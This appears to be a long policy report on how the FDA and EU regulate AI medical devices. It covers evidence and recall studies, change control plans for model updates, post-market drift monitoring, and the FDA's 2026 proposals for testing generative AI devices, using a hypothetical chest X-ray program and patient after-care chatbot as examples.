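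The FDA has been slow to finish its guidance on AI-enabled device software. It planned to publish the draft by September 2024 but missed that date, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). In fiscal 2026 it listed the final version among its lower priorities. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said at a conference in 2026 that her staff were working through the public comments and planned a final version (MedTech Dive, 2026). On 1 October the agency moved it to the top priorities for the following 12 months, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). The guidance was still a draft 21 months after publication, and the FDA could finish it as late as September 2027 and still meet its new target.

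### What authorised devices were tested on

Several research groups have tried to measure how well devices already on the market meet these standards. All of them rely on public records, mainly the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises a device.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and July 2023. The summaries for 323 devices (47%) did not name a study design. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160. A study of 300 patients could estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points only if almost half of them had the condition. Only 127 summaries gave the number of test sites. The median was four, which would satisfy the FDA's suggestion of at least three. Only 60 summaries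 gave separate results for groups such as men and women.

Reporting has improved in some respects. Lin and colleagues found that 19% of the devices authorised since 2021 had such subgroup results, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. Among the 2024 authorisations, however, Almarie and colleagues found that only 29% of summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% gave patients' race or ethnicity. The 29% understates how many makers reported a suitable measure, because sensitivity and specificity do not apply to software that only sharpens images or measures organs.

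Sivakumar and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 717 radiology devices authorised up to June 2024 to see how makers had tested them. They found some form of clinical testing for 208 devices (29%), testing with a human operator for 56 (8%), and prospective testing, in which researchers collect data on new patients according to a plan, for 33 (5%). Only six devices had all three. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries vary in completeness and may leave out tests. Even so, the 8% is striking because most of these devices are meant for use by a person.

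Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence beyond accuracy for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They checked the FDA's summary pages for clinical trial registration numbers and searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles that combined a device's name with terms such as "mortality". They could link 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials and only 3 (0.2%) to results that patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to live normally. In radiology, they linked 3 of 1,059 devices to trials. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 9 of the 34 enrolled fewer than 100 people.

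The figure of 3 in 1,357 is easy to misread. A maker writes its summary before authorisation, so the summary would not normally mention a trial that began afterwards. The PubMed search would miss an article that called the product by another name. Publication counts also depend heavily on the method. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted only peer-reviewed articles linked to a registered trial and found them for 12 devices (0.9%). Lin and colleagues searched for any article that analysed a device's performance and found at least one for 272 of their 691 devices (39%).

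A device may have been tested even if public records don't show it. The FDA's reviewers see the full application, including test reports that the company never publishes, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing public evidence does not mean that oversight was deficient. The gap still matters to hospitals, which must choose products without seeing the applications. A public model card of the kind that the FDA proposes would help them and would make studies like these more reliable.

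A trial of patient outcomes would make little sense for many of the 1,357 devices. Some are scanners with built-in AI, and nobody would expect a trial to show that a faster scan reduces deaths. The finding is more troubling for products that influence treatment. An outcome trial of the X-ray program would be possible but very large, because unexpected urgent collapses are rare and deaths from a delayed reading are rarer still. A trial that measured time to treatment would need far fewer patients.

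### Recalls

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked for a link between weak testing and later failures, which would strengthen the case for more evidence. They matched 950 authorised devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and used the public summaries to sort them by whether they had no reported validation, a test on existing data, or a prospective study. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of authorisation, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

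After adjustment for company type, period and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it. The 95% confidence interval was 1.6 to 4.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may play a part.

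The study can't show that the missing validation caused the recalls. It relied on published validation reports, did not count software updates that makers did not label as recalls, and had little follow-up time for devices authorised after 2022. Product type might also explain the link, because large listed companies make many of the scanners with AI built in, and a scanner has more parts that can fail than a program does. The study did not adjust for whether a device was a machine or stand-alone software.

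The 113 recalls of 40 devices that Lin and colleagues catalogued support this doubt. Software problems caused three-quarters of them, but often in software that had nothing to do with a learned model. For example, scans were lost or sent to several patients, machines started slowly, and data failed to transmit properly. No test of a model's accuracy would have caught these problems. Lee and colleagues, however, attributed 109 of their 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, and better validation might have prevented some of those. The association is a good reason to ask a maker without published validation what it tested, but it is weak evidence that any particular test would have prevented a recall.

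### Too much proof or too little

Companies complain that regulators ask for too much proof, or do not make clear how much they want. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, told the FDA that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. The Chamber therefore accepts that rules can also be too weak. Its letter, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), is about generative AI devices, which raise further testing problems, but makers of simpler products make similar arguments.

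Abulibdeh and colleagues argue, by contrast, that regulators ask for too little evidence. They object that the 510(k) route lets each new device rely on an earlier one that may itself have had little testing, whereas companies typically have to run large randomised trials for new drugs. In their view, the market does not make up for this gap. Investors reward a start-up more for FDA clearance than for proof that patients benefit, and insurers may pay for a cleared device without such proof, so a company that runs a trial bears a cost that its competitors avoid.

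The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug's formula stays the same for decades, so a trial remains relevant, but a company may have replaced its software by the time a three-year trial ends. A program that only reorders a reading list can also do less harm than most drugs.

The two complaints also partly concern different kinds of evidence. Companies object mainly to the documentation and to not knowing what reviewers will accept, while critics want studies in real hospitals. An accuracy test on an enriched set of archived images is fairly cheap once the company has the images, and it is reasonable to ask every maker for a good one. Such a test could show whether the X-ray program finds collapsed lungs, but only a study in working hospitals could show whether patients get treatment sooner. That study costs much more, and its results matter most for products that doctors act on immediately.

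Stricter rules probably reduce approvals. Sivakumar and colleagues note that approvals of radiology AI products have declined in the European Union as its regulations have changed, while the number of peer-reviewed studies of clinical outcomes has risen. This timing does not prove that the rules caused either trend, but supporters and critics of stricter rules would both expect this trade-off.

Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective studies before clearance or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would let the maker of the X-ray program start selling it based on the archive study and use the revenue to pay for the larger study. The company would need hospitals willing to collect the data, and the FDA would have to be willing to withdraw a product that radiologists already depended on.

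## Updating a model after approval

The FDA authorises one version of a device. If the maker of the X-ray program retrains its model, it must decide whether the new version differs enough to need its own application.

### When a change needs a new application

The maker of a 510(k) device must file a new 510(k) before selling a version with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or with a major change in intended use. The test is broader for devices with premarket approval, which generally need a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The company applies these tests itself and documents smaller changes in its quality system, and an FDA inspector can later challenge its decision. Retraining the X-ray program would usually require an application because new weights can alter its answer for any image, while correcting a spelling mistake on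 its screen would not.

By the end of 2024, makers had filed 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices with premarket approval, or about 32 per device (Carvalho, 2025, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*). Few of those devices use AI.

Suppose the company wanted to release an improved model every three months. Zapotoczny and colleagues found a median review time of 134 days for 510(k) devices. At that rate, reviewing a year's four updates one after another would take 536 days, and the company would still be waiting for a decision on the third at the end of the first year.

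The FDA has a faster application, the Special 510(k), for some changes to a company's own device, and aims to decide these within 30 days. It accepts these applications only where well-established methods exist to evaluate the change, so a retrained model that needs a new set of patient images may not qualify. Collecting and labelling those images also delays the update. A company therefore has a reason to save up improvements and release them together every year or two, even when it already has the data to correct a known weakness.

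Exempting some products from 510(k) review would remove the wait, but the FDA recently denied a petition to do this for software that helps doctors detect disease on images, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of devices listed up to April 2026. The review interprets the denial as confirmation that the agency prefers to handle updates through predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), in which a maker gets permission for future changes in advance.

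### Drift

A model can need an update because its input data has changed, even if its maker has no improvement to offer. Suppose a hospital replaces an old X-ray machine with one from another manufacturer, and the new machine's software smooths out grain in the image. Radiologists may not notice the difference, and those who do adapt quickly. But a program that detects collapsed lungs recognises a small collapse partly from a thin, faint line at the edge of the lung, which smoothing makes fainter. If the program gives each image a score from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.5, a collapse that would have scored 0.56 on the old machine might score 0.47 on the new one and no longer be flagged, even though nobody has changed the program.

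Drift can also come from a change in the patients. If the share of X-rays that show a collapsed lung falls from 2% to 1%, a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity keeps the same error rates, but the share of its flags that are correct falls from about 16% to about 8%. Radiologists who see twelve flags for every real collapse may start to ignore them. Retraining would not necessarily help in this case, but retraining on images from the new machine probably would help in the other.

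Locking a model prevents neither problem. Carvalho argues that requiring makers to lock a device or submit a new filing after each modification often leads to worse performance, because they cannot readily use data collected since approval. The requirement protects patients from changes that nobody outside the company has checked, but it can also leave their hospital using a version that no longer suits it.

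### From discussion paper to law

In a discussion paper of April 2019, the FDA proposed reviewing planned changes to a model in advance. A maker would describe in its original application what it expected to change and how it would control the changes. If the FDA agreed, the maker could later make those changes without returning to the agency.

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress enacted on 29 December 2022, lets a maker change a device without a new 510(k) or a supplement if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The section covers all types of devices, not only those that use AI. The FDA can require the maker to tell users if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

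The agency published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) followed as the final version on 4 December 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of the reissued text, describe the same three parts as the December version:

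- a description of modifications, which lists the planned changes;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each change;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes separately and together.

The changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a few specific ones that the company can test. The agency will also consider plans in which software updates itself, so an adaptive model is possible in principle. It advises makers of such products to limit the range of automatic updates and to discuss them with reviewers before applying. A plan can also let one hospital's version differ from another's if the company explains which local conditions justify the difference.

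A competitor using the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. Without this rule, a company could claim equivalence to a model that no reviewer had examined.

### A plan for the X-ray program

The hypothetical company might ask for permission to make two changes. It could retrain the model on new frontal chest X-rays of adults, up to four times a year, to find more collapsed lungs or reduce false alarms. It could also extend the model to X-ray machines from other manufacturers, if their images meet a minimum resolution. The FDA lists both kinds of change as potentially suitable for a plan. An engineer would approve every release, and all hospitals would receive the same version.

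The protocol would require the company to test each new version on 400 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 400 without, from at least three US hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists would label each image. A quarter of the collapses would have to be small, so that the company could not pass by choosing an easier test. At least half of the images would have to be new each time, because a company that keeps testing versions on the same images will eventually choose one that happens to do well on them.

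The company would release a new version only if it met every limit in this table that applied to the change.

| Measure | Limit for release |
|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs flagged | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval at least 90%, which means about 372 of 400 |
| Other images flagged | Upper end of the 95% confidence interval at most 10%, which means about 28 of 400 |
| Comparison with the version that the FDA reviewed, on the same images | At most 8 fewer collapsed lungs flagged |
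| Each sex, age band and make of machine, with at least 50 collapsed lungs in each group | At least 85% flagged |
| A newly added make of machine | At least 126 of 139 collapsed lungs flagged |
| Time for a flagged image to reach the top of the list | At most two minutes |

The company would compare each update with the version that the FDA reviewed, not with the previous update, because small losses could otherwise add up to a large one. The limit for groups is hard to set. A version that truly finds 93% of collapses in every group would fall below the 85% limit in a group of 50 about 2% of the time. With ten groups, a good version could fail by chance as often as one time in five. A looser limit would block fewer good versions but let through more that do badly for some patients.

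In the impact assessment, the company would explain that retraining could improve the average but worsen results for older patients or for one make of machine, and that the limits for groups reduce this risk. It would also have to consider how the two changes affect each other. Training on images from a new machine could make the program worse on images from the old ones, so the company would test every supported make after every update. If a released version did badly in use, hospitals would go back to the previous one.

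Two weeks before each release, the company would send hospitals a notice with the version number, the reason for the update, the data behind it, and the test results for the old and new versions. It would update the instructions for use at the same time. The FDA also recommends a statement in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan, so that users know its performance may change.

If a group of hospitals bought a new make of X-ray machine, the company could collect images from it, retrain the model and release the new version under the plan, as long as it met the limits. The company could not use the plan to start analysing children's X-rays, because the program's intended use covers only adults. That would need a new application, however well the program performed. A retrained version that flagged only 365 of the 400 collapsed lungs would also fall outside the plan, even though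 the plan lists retraining. If the company sold that version anyway, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" in the FDA's terms, and the agency could seize it or go to court.

The FDA makes the same distinction in its examples. A company could retrain an intensive-care alarm to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, as Healthcare Dive reported, but it could not add a new kind of prediction. A company could extend a tool that assesses skin lesions to more smartphones with adequate cameras, but could not let patients use it on themselves.

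At least one company has described a real update of this kind. The FDA authorised Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, through the De Novo route, together with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for its update. The new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets, no patient could appear in both the training and test data, and subgroup results could not be meaningfully worse than the earlier version's.

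### How many makers use a plan

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers looked for four elements in the published information, counting the notice to users separately from the protocol. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a notification plan for 74%, an impact assessment for 72%, and all four for 72%. A missing element may mean only that the maker left it out of the public summary, since the FDA reviews the full plan.

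The review of radiology devices counted 37 AI devices with a plan up to April 2026. Dabek and colleagues found 43 up to the end of 2025. The later count is probably lower because public records are poor. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the difference by hand. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but both counts are small.

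Several explanations are plausible, and they do not all have the same support.

The best evidence is for timing. Of the 34 radiology devices with a plan, the FDA cleared 22 in 2025, after it published the final guidance. Carvalho counted 15 AI devices with a plan by the end of 2024, which suggests about 28 more in 2025, or roughly 8% of that year's authorisations. This is only an estimate, because it combines counts from different researchers. Even so, 8% after a year is low for a tool meant to solve a problem that nearly every maker of a machine learning model could face.

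Cost is a reasonable explanation, but nobody has measured its effect. IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, acknowledges in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) that a plan adds preparation time, raises initial costs and may delay the launch. It suggests that a company worried about delay could submit the plan with its first application for a change instead of its original application. But that company would still have to wait for one ordinary review before benefiting from the plan.

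The rules also make it hard to add a plan later. FDA officials said in a webinar that companies with a cleared device would need a new 510(k) to add one (*Final Guidance*, transcript, 2025). This helps explain why older products lack plans, but it can't explain the 5.4%, because all 794 devices had just gone through an application that could have included a plan.

Some companies may have proposed a plan and failed to get it authorised. If the FDA and the company cannot settle problems with a plan, the agency may authorise the device once the company withdraws it. The device would then appear in the statistics as one without a plan, and there is no public count of such cases.

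Plans are optional, and other makers may not want one. Makers of scanners with built-in AI may have little reason to retrain often. A company whose next version will detect a new disease cannot use a plan for that change, because the new version would have a different intended use. Nobody has surveyed makers to find out how common these reasons are.

Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could generally get a plan authorised, so the process does not seem limited to large companies with regulatory experts. They concluded that "unidentified barriers" remain.

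### Changes under European law

The MDR has no formal equivalent of a PCCP. A company tells its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. If the notified body has certified a device's technical documentation, it must also approve changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the main official guidance on which changes are significant covers only older products still on sale under the previous directives. For other devices, what counts as significant depends largely on the notified body and the company's own procedures.

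The AI Act is more permissive. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems, or a change in the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the maker specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications if the maker described them in the technical documentation and the notified body assessed them at the start.

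This resembles the American plan, but the Act does not specify how much detail the maker must give. The Act does define "substantial", so Carvalho's complaint that the term has no clear definition is too strong, but the definition leaves a lot of room for judgement. The European Commission has to publish guidelines on it.

The larger difficulty is that the two European laws use different tests. The maker of the X-ray program could describe its four updates a year in its AI Act file and have them accepted as planned, but an update that affected the program's performance could still need the notified body's approval under the MDR. The AI Act's allowance for planned updates is therefore not equivalent to section 515C in the United States.

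A company that sells in both markets might have to keep an older model in Europe while American hospitals used the new one. It would then have to support two versions and investigate complaints about each. The IMDRF hopes its common principles will bring countries' approaches closer together, but it does not require any country to accept plans, and it warns manufacturers that some may not.

### Finding out how a model performs in use

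Before a company can update a model by any route, it has to learn that the model needs updating. American law relies mostly on reports of harm. A maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if the malfunction happened again. Urgent cases have a deadline of five working days. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices.

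The European rules require more. A maker must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. It must also collect and analyse data on each device throughout the device's life, report significant increases in less serious incidents, and write regular safety reports for all but the lowest-risk class of device.

Reports of harm are a poor way to detect drift. Most misses by the X-ray program only delay a diagnosis, and nobody has to report a delay that does no harm. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the program would miss more cases, but each miss would look like an ordinary error. Recalls, which Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied for 903 AI devices, also cover only problems that somebody has noticed.

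The company could monitor the program's output instead, which is easier because it doesn't require correct answers. This would reveal some problems but not the most dangerous one, a drop in sensitivity. When 2% of scans show a collapse, the program normally flags 11.6% of all scans. If it began wrongly flagging 15% of the scans without a collapse instead of 10%, the total would rise to 16.5%, and the company would soon notice. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the total would fall only to 11.4%, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation.

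Someone has to compare the program's flags with a diagnosis to find the collapsed lungs it missed. A sample of about 86 collapsed lungs gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A hospital that takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year would see that many cases in under three months, but one that takes 5,000 would need about ten months. The larger hospital would also need about ten months to collect enough cases from the new machine if that machine took only a quarter of its images. A maker could collect results faster by combining many hospitals, but the average might hide a fall at just one of them.

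The radiologists' reports, the obvious source of diagnoses, are not independent of the program, because a radiologist who trusts it may look less carefully at images it has not flagged. If both miss the same collapse, the comparison will count the program's result as correct. Having other radiologists reread a sample without seeing the flags would avoid this. Three readers who each spent a minute per image on 4,300 images, enough to include about 86 collapses, would need 215 hours in total.

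The FDA recommends that makers include monitoring in a PCCP where it applies. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the agency expects details such as triggers for action, the frequency of checks and criteria for returning to an earlier version. The review of radiology devices found no continuous monitoring or drift thresholds in the public summaries, though the full plans may contain them. Hospitals therefore cannot tell from the summaries what the maker monitors and what they must monitor themselves.

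In the FDA's funding law for fiscal 2026, Congress gave the agency 90 days to report on any changes in the law it would need to oversee the performance of AI devices after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA had already asked the public in September 2025 for ways to measure performance in real use.

Giving regulators more power to demand monitoring would not settle who pays for it. In Europe, the maker must fund its own surveillance system and will presumably recover the cost through its prices. The AI Act will also require hospitals to monitor the systems they use. In the United States, the maker pays to investigate complaints and report harm, but for most 510(k) devices no general rule requires either the maker or the hospital to measure accuracy after the sale. Responsibility for that depends on the contract between them, which may not cover it.

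The maker has the model and can spread the cost of checking it over its customers, but it has a commercial interest in not finding a problem. Hospitals usually get no extra payment for checking software, although they have the images, the reports and the patients at risk. A hospital that takes 5,000 chest X-rays a year would pay about as much to set up the comparison as a large academic centre, and would then wait ten months for the result.

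## Approving generative AI for medical use

The X-ray program gives one of two answers about each image, so its maker can check every answer against the correct one. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, in response to whatever a user types, says or uploads. The same invented company might use it to build an after-care program for patients sent home after treatment for a collapsed lung. Patients could ask the program anything, from whether they may fly to whether a new pain matters. Neither makers nor regulators have a settled method for proving that such a program is safe enough to sell.

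### Why the usual study fails

Past chest X-rays are fairly representative of the images that the X-ray program will receive. But no hospital has a record of the questions patients will ask a program that doesn't exist yet, and patients could ask about anything, including a child's fever or an overdose. Conversations add to the difficulty because each answer depends on what came before. If a patient could reply in any of five ways at each of ten turns, there would be almost ten million possible conversations.

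The company would also struggle to define a correct answer. If a patient asks about flying next week, the program could tell him to wait until an X-ray shows that the lung has fully expanded, or to ask his surgeon. A doctor might accept either. An answer can also be accurate but dangerous because it leaves out a warning. Sensitivity and specificity don't suit answers like these, so clinicians have to grade them against written criteria, and they don't always agree.

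The program may answer the same question differently each time. If it gives dangerous advice in one run out of 20, a tester who asks once will usually see a good answer, and would have to ask 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. Asking 500 test questions 59 times each would produce 29,500 answers, which would take a clinician nearly 1,000 hours to grade at two minutes each. The company could set the model to always choose its most likely wording. That removes most of the variation in answers to identical questions, but the program may still respond differently if a patient rephrases the question.

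Many device makers will build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and often runs on its own servers. The supplier can update that model at any time, so the program a device maker sells could differ from the one it tested, even if the device maker changed nothing.

### What the FDA has cleared so far

One way round these problems is to keep the generative part of a product away from the medical decision. In UpDoc's software, which follows up patients between visits to the doctor, a language model holds the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the clinical response and a clinician supervises. The FDA cleared the product through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised. Innolitics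 stresses that the FDA did not clear an autonomous "LLM physician".

This design makes most of the problem conventional, because the maker can test a fixed protocol rule by rule, like the air-bubble rule in an infusion pump. The model only has to understand the patient and pass on the result. It can still do harm if a patient reports a reading of 150 and the model records 115, because the protocol will then respond to the wrong number. But the company can count these errors, because each reading has a right answer. Such a product can give medical advice only where somebody has written a rule.

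It is unclear whether UpDoc counts as generative AI. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. The agency might classify the product by the protocol that determines its decisions rather than the model that generates the conversation.

Several products in development would give the model a larger role. The FDA has granted breakthrough designation, which offers closer contact with reviewers but not permission to sell, to tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports. Other companies are keeping to uses that the FDA does not regulate. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives personal wellness recommendations, and said that it needed no submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer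 at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are taking this approach until the FDA clarifies what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for future applications. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

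The FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices instead of the draft guidance many companies had expected, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that the FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices came years before the main guidance, and that the agency made policy through individual decisions in the meantime. A company that applies now may therefore help set the standard for everyone else.

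In the paper, the FDA discusses what it might ask of generative products that qualify as devices. It does not say which products qualify. That still depends on intended use and on exemptions such as the one for decision support.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA proposes to judge each function of a product on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, with four levels: giving information without directing anyone to act, giving information that directs action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it, from limited to severe. The examples below come from the paper, as Innolitics summarises them.

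| Function | What the software does | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Gives information | Low |
| Advises a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department | Gives information that directs action | High |
| Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Takes action | Lower than for the stroke orders |
| Starts the orders for clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke | Takes action | High |

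The last two rows show why the FDA wants both scales. Both functions act without being told to, so they rank about the same on the first scale. But an unnecessary antibiotic usually does limited harm, while a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke came from bleeding. The chest-pain adviser takes no action itself but still ranks above the antibiotic prescriber for harm, because a patient it wrongly reassures may stay home with a heart attack.

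A function could move up the grid if its users are less able to spot a mistake, as patients may be compared with clinicians, and generalists compared with specialists. The FDA is considering a higher place for functions that produce measurements or processed signals, because users often can't check them, according to *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not move a function down. The agency would also count harm from excessive caution, such as sending every worried patient to hospital.

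The after-care program would play more than one role. When a patient asks what a collapsed lung is, the program gives information. If he mentions ten minutes later that he is short of breath and the program tells him to rest, it is directing his care in what could be an emergency. For this reason, the FDA is considering evaluating such products over realistic conversations, so the company could not rely on the typical exchange being harmless.

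In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, with independence in place of the probability of harm. The comparison is useful but loose, because a program's independence affects the chance that somebody catches its mistakes but doesn't indicate how often it makes them. Only testing can measure that rate, and Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much testing each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

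### Testing software as if it were a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative AI, similar to the way doctors are assessed. Doctors pass examinations, practise under supervision and face further checks during their careers, but they are not tested on every case they might meet. The FDA's approach would use standard tests, called benchmarks, followed by what it calls clinical confirmation. It would apply these to the finished product in the form users will receive, and high scores for the foundation model alone would not be enough, because the maker's instructions, safeguards and screens also shape the answers.

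The paper lists ten elements that benchmarks might cover. A manufacturer would use those that suit its product's purpose and risk. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Element | What the maker would test | Example for the after-care program |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Whether it raises the alarm in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm | A patient mentions mild pain, then breathlessness several messages later |
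| Staying within scope | Whether it resists manipulation and drift but still answers proper questions | A user claims to be a nurse and asks for opioid doses |
| Admitting uncertainty | Whether it avoids false confidence and defers to a clinician | A patient asks about something on which guidelines disagree |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | A pregnant patient asks which painkiller is safe |
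| Gathering information | Whether it asks follow-up questions before settling on an explanation | A patient writes only "my chest hurts" |
| Calculation | Doses, units and implausible values | A patient gives a temperature of 98 with no unit |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy and no pressure on the user | A frightened patient reads poorly |
| Robustness | Consistent answers across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | The same question in ten different wordings |
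| Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and reading levels | Patients describe the same symptom in different dialects |
| Agentic competence | Safe planning, noticing failed tools, and asking a person before irreversible steps | The program tries to book an X-ray and the booking system returns an error |

The last element applies only to agentic systems, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks or use other software. The other elements address most of the reasons the usual study fails. Robustness tests deal with variation between runs, and scope tests deal with questions the maker never anticipated. Choosing the test questions is still difficult, because they are a sample from a population that nobody can define.

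The FDA would expect the maker to commit to methods and pass marks in advance, as usual, and to grade answers against criteria that come from clinical guidelines or that experts have validated. The graders should be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. Public benchmarks are convenient but may be unreliable, because the foundation model may have seen the questions during training, every product may score near the maximum, and the questions may not resemble real use. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asks whether qualified outside organisations could hold secret test sets or run part of the assessment.

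A grader could be a language model, provided that it meets the same standard of independence. Innolitics, which has argued for this since 2024, gives the example of clinicians grading 1,000 reports to train an automatic judge that grades the next 9,000. This would reduce the clinicians' work but not eliminate it. If 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous and the judge classifies 95% of both good and bad answers correctly, it will mark 590 as dangerous, and 495 of those will be fine. Clinicians would have to read all 590, and the judge would still miss five dangerous answers. It would miss more if it shared the program's mistakes, as it might if both came from models with similar training.

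### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can't show how a product performs with real users in a real clinic. The FDA therefore describes five ways to confirm the results, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the product on inputs from past patients and can add artificial cases where real ones are scarce.
2. In a shadow deployment, the product works on live cases, but the staff treating the patients never see its output.
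3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the product.
4. Clinicians judge the product's output on real cases, in some designs without knowing whether a person or a program produced it.
5. The maker runs a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. Huang and colleagues in effect ran a shadow deployment when they hid their system's alerts from clinicians. That method suits a program that reads images but not one that holds conversations. In a shadow deployment of the after-care program, patients would still be talking to a nurse, so their next message would respond to her and not to the program. Old transcripts have the same problem, because those patients were also responding to someone else. The company could use either method to test single replies, but its first real test of a whole conversation would probably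 be with actors playing patients.

It would also need something to compare the program with. For open-ended answers, according to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA mentions these options: an established clinical standard, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of clinicians in ordinary practice. The agency also asks whether the program should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. Digital Health Insights observes that human clinicians face no fixed limit on mistakes, so there is no obvious human equivalent to an accuracy threshold for software.

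The choice of comparison could decide whether the program passes. If it gave dangerous advice in 2% of conversations and a hospital's telephone nurses did so in 3%, it would beat the nurses but might fail against a panel that tolerated no dangerous answers. To have an 80% chance of showing that it is better than the nurses, the company would need about 3,800 conversations in each group, many times the 139 collapsed lungs in the basic study of the X-ray program. The FDA acknowledges the difficulty and asks how makers should choose endpoints and sample sizes.

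### Less certainty before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative device when authorising it if the maker then monitored it closely. It suggests repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift. A change control plan could cover some updates.

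Innolitics is enthusiastic about monitoring products after sale. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, and that companies must do it before they have revenue, so some run out of money before reaching the market. Monitoring can also catch failures that no earlier study would predict. Innolitics earns money from companies that want a faster route to market, but its point about the limits of a single study is sound, particularly for software whose supplier may alter it.

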